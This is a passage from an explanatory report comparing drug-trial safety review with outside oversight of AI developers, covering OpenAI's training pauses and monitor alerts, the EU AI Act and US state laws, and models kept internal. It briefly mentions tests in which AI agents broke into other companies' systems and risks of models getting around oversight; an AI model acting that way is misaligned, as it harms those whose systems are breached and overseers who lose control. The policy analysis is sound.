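Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule in good faith when its limits are unclear. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect both the company and its staff.

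They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside assessors less access. The agreements announced the following month were narrower than Altman had promised, but that does not show that the dismissals were the reason. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the case as evidence against self-policing.

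A trial investigator is in a stronger position than an OpenAI employee because the law requires investigators to report significant safety information to their ethics committee, so a report can't easily count as a breach of trust. OpenAI was under investigation and also decided whether an employee had said too much to the people investigating it.

### What governments can stop

The closest legal counterpart to a clinical hold is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their market access. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

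Market restrictions apply to a model that a company offers to others. The Commission's power to act earlier is less certain. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The FDA, by contrast, can stop a phase 1 trial years before the drug goes on sale.

The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares their requirements, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

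| Law | Main requirements or powers | Can officials halt a release? | Can officials halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, market restrictions and fines | Yes | Doubtful |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No | No |
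| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No | No |

A court might still order a developer to stop an activity in a particular case. But none of the three state laws gives any official the power to halt a training run by telephone, as the FDA can halt a trial. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

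Illinois comes closest to outside review, because its audits are compulsory. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its procedures, but it will often come too late to affect a particular training run. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and its second 11 days at most, so either could have started and ended between audits.

### Models that never leave the company

If reviewers can block only a model's release, a company can avoid their veto by not releasing it. Staff could still use the model internally, for example to train its successor.

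Several safeguards cover the release of a model more clearly than its training or internal use. The terms that OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general mention a power to halt releases but not training. The EU's clearest power is over the market, and Anthropic's pause of 30 November applied only to general releases. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model at OpenAI but can't publish results about it. A model with alarming results could therefore escape both the veto and public criticism if OpenAI never released it.

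Three measures partly close this gap. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's framework for complying with that law and the EU's rules also covers some internal use, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. METR designed its review of four developers to recur periodically instead of waiting for a release, although each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

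Existing laws may also cover AI models that a developer uses only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could include internal use in most of them. Relying on that interpretation would be risky, because a developer could dispute it in court while continuing to use the model. In medicine, a sponsor that appeals against a clinical hold must keep the trial stopped during the appeal.

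### The two systems compared

The table compares a typical early drug trial with current practice at the leading AI developers.

| | Early drug trial | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers | The sponsor, under a protocol that the regulator and ethics committee have reviewed | The developer; at Anthropic, its trust must approve outside reviewers |
| What they see | Each participant's results, sometimes with the treatment | Models, tests and records that the developer agrees to share |
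| What silence means | The next cohort waits | Work continues unless the developer's own rules require approval |
| Who can overrule them | Nobody, if the protocol gives the committee the decision | The developer, which need not follow outside advice |
| Who approves a restart | The committee, if the trial meets preset conditions; otherwise the authorities | The developer |
| What becomes public | Often the results, rarely the charter or minutes | Redacted reports, with little or nothing on some internal models |

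An AI developer could object that the medical column shows the strictest kind of committee. In a large trial, dosing continues unless the data monitoring committee objects, and the sponsor can reject its advice. Even the FDA lets a new trial begin if it has not objected within 30 days. OpenAI's assessors look quite like a data monitoring committee, and in some respects better. Transluce takes no fee and can tell the public what it was unable to see, whereas committee members are usually paid by the sponsor and keep their minutes private until the trial ends.

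The two systems are less alike when the company rejects the advice. If a trial sponsor ignores its safety review committee, a regulator or an ethics committee may still be able to stop the trial. If OpenAI ignored an assessor's warning about a training run, the assessor could complain to the Safety and Security Committee and perhaps publish a redacted report months later.

Developers could also point out that their arrangements are new. Monitoring committees took more than 20 years after the Greenberg Report to become routine in industry trials, and US law still seldom requires them. But regulators already had power over drug trials when companies adopted these committees, while AI developers are trying to build the advisory part of oversight before regulators have similar power over them.

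Commercial secrecy is a poor argument against a binding board. Data monitoring committees keep results confidential to protect the trial, yet they can still recommend ending it. An AI board could likewise refuse permission without publishing technical details. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge the board, so its members' independence would matter more.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. A drug trial has natural breaks between cohorts, but a training run can continue day and night, and every idle day wastes expensive computing power. However, developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one, so a pause delays the run without destroying the work already done.

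Outsiders could not meet every time a monitor raises an alert, so OpenAI's rule that staff must explain an alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity is better suited to handling alerts. But outsiders could decide whether a halted run may resume. Kosov and colleagues expect a safety review committee to decide within 72 hours of receiving its data. OpenAI's second pause lasted at least six days, so an outside panel that already knew the models would probably have had time to review that restart.
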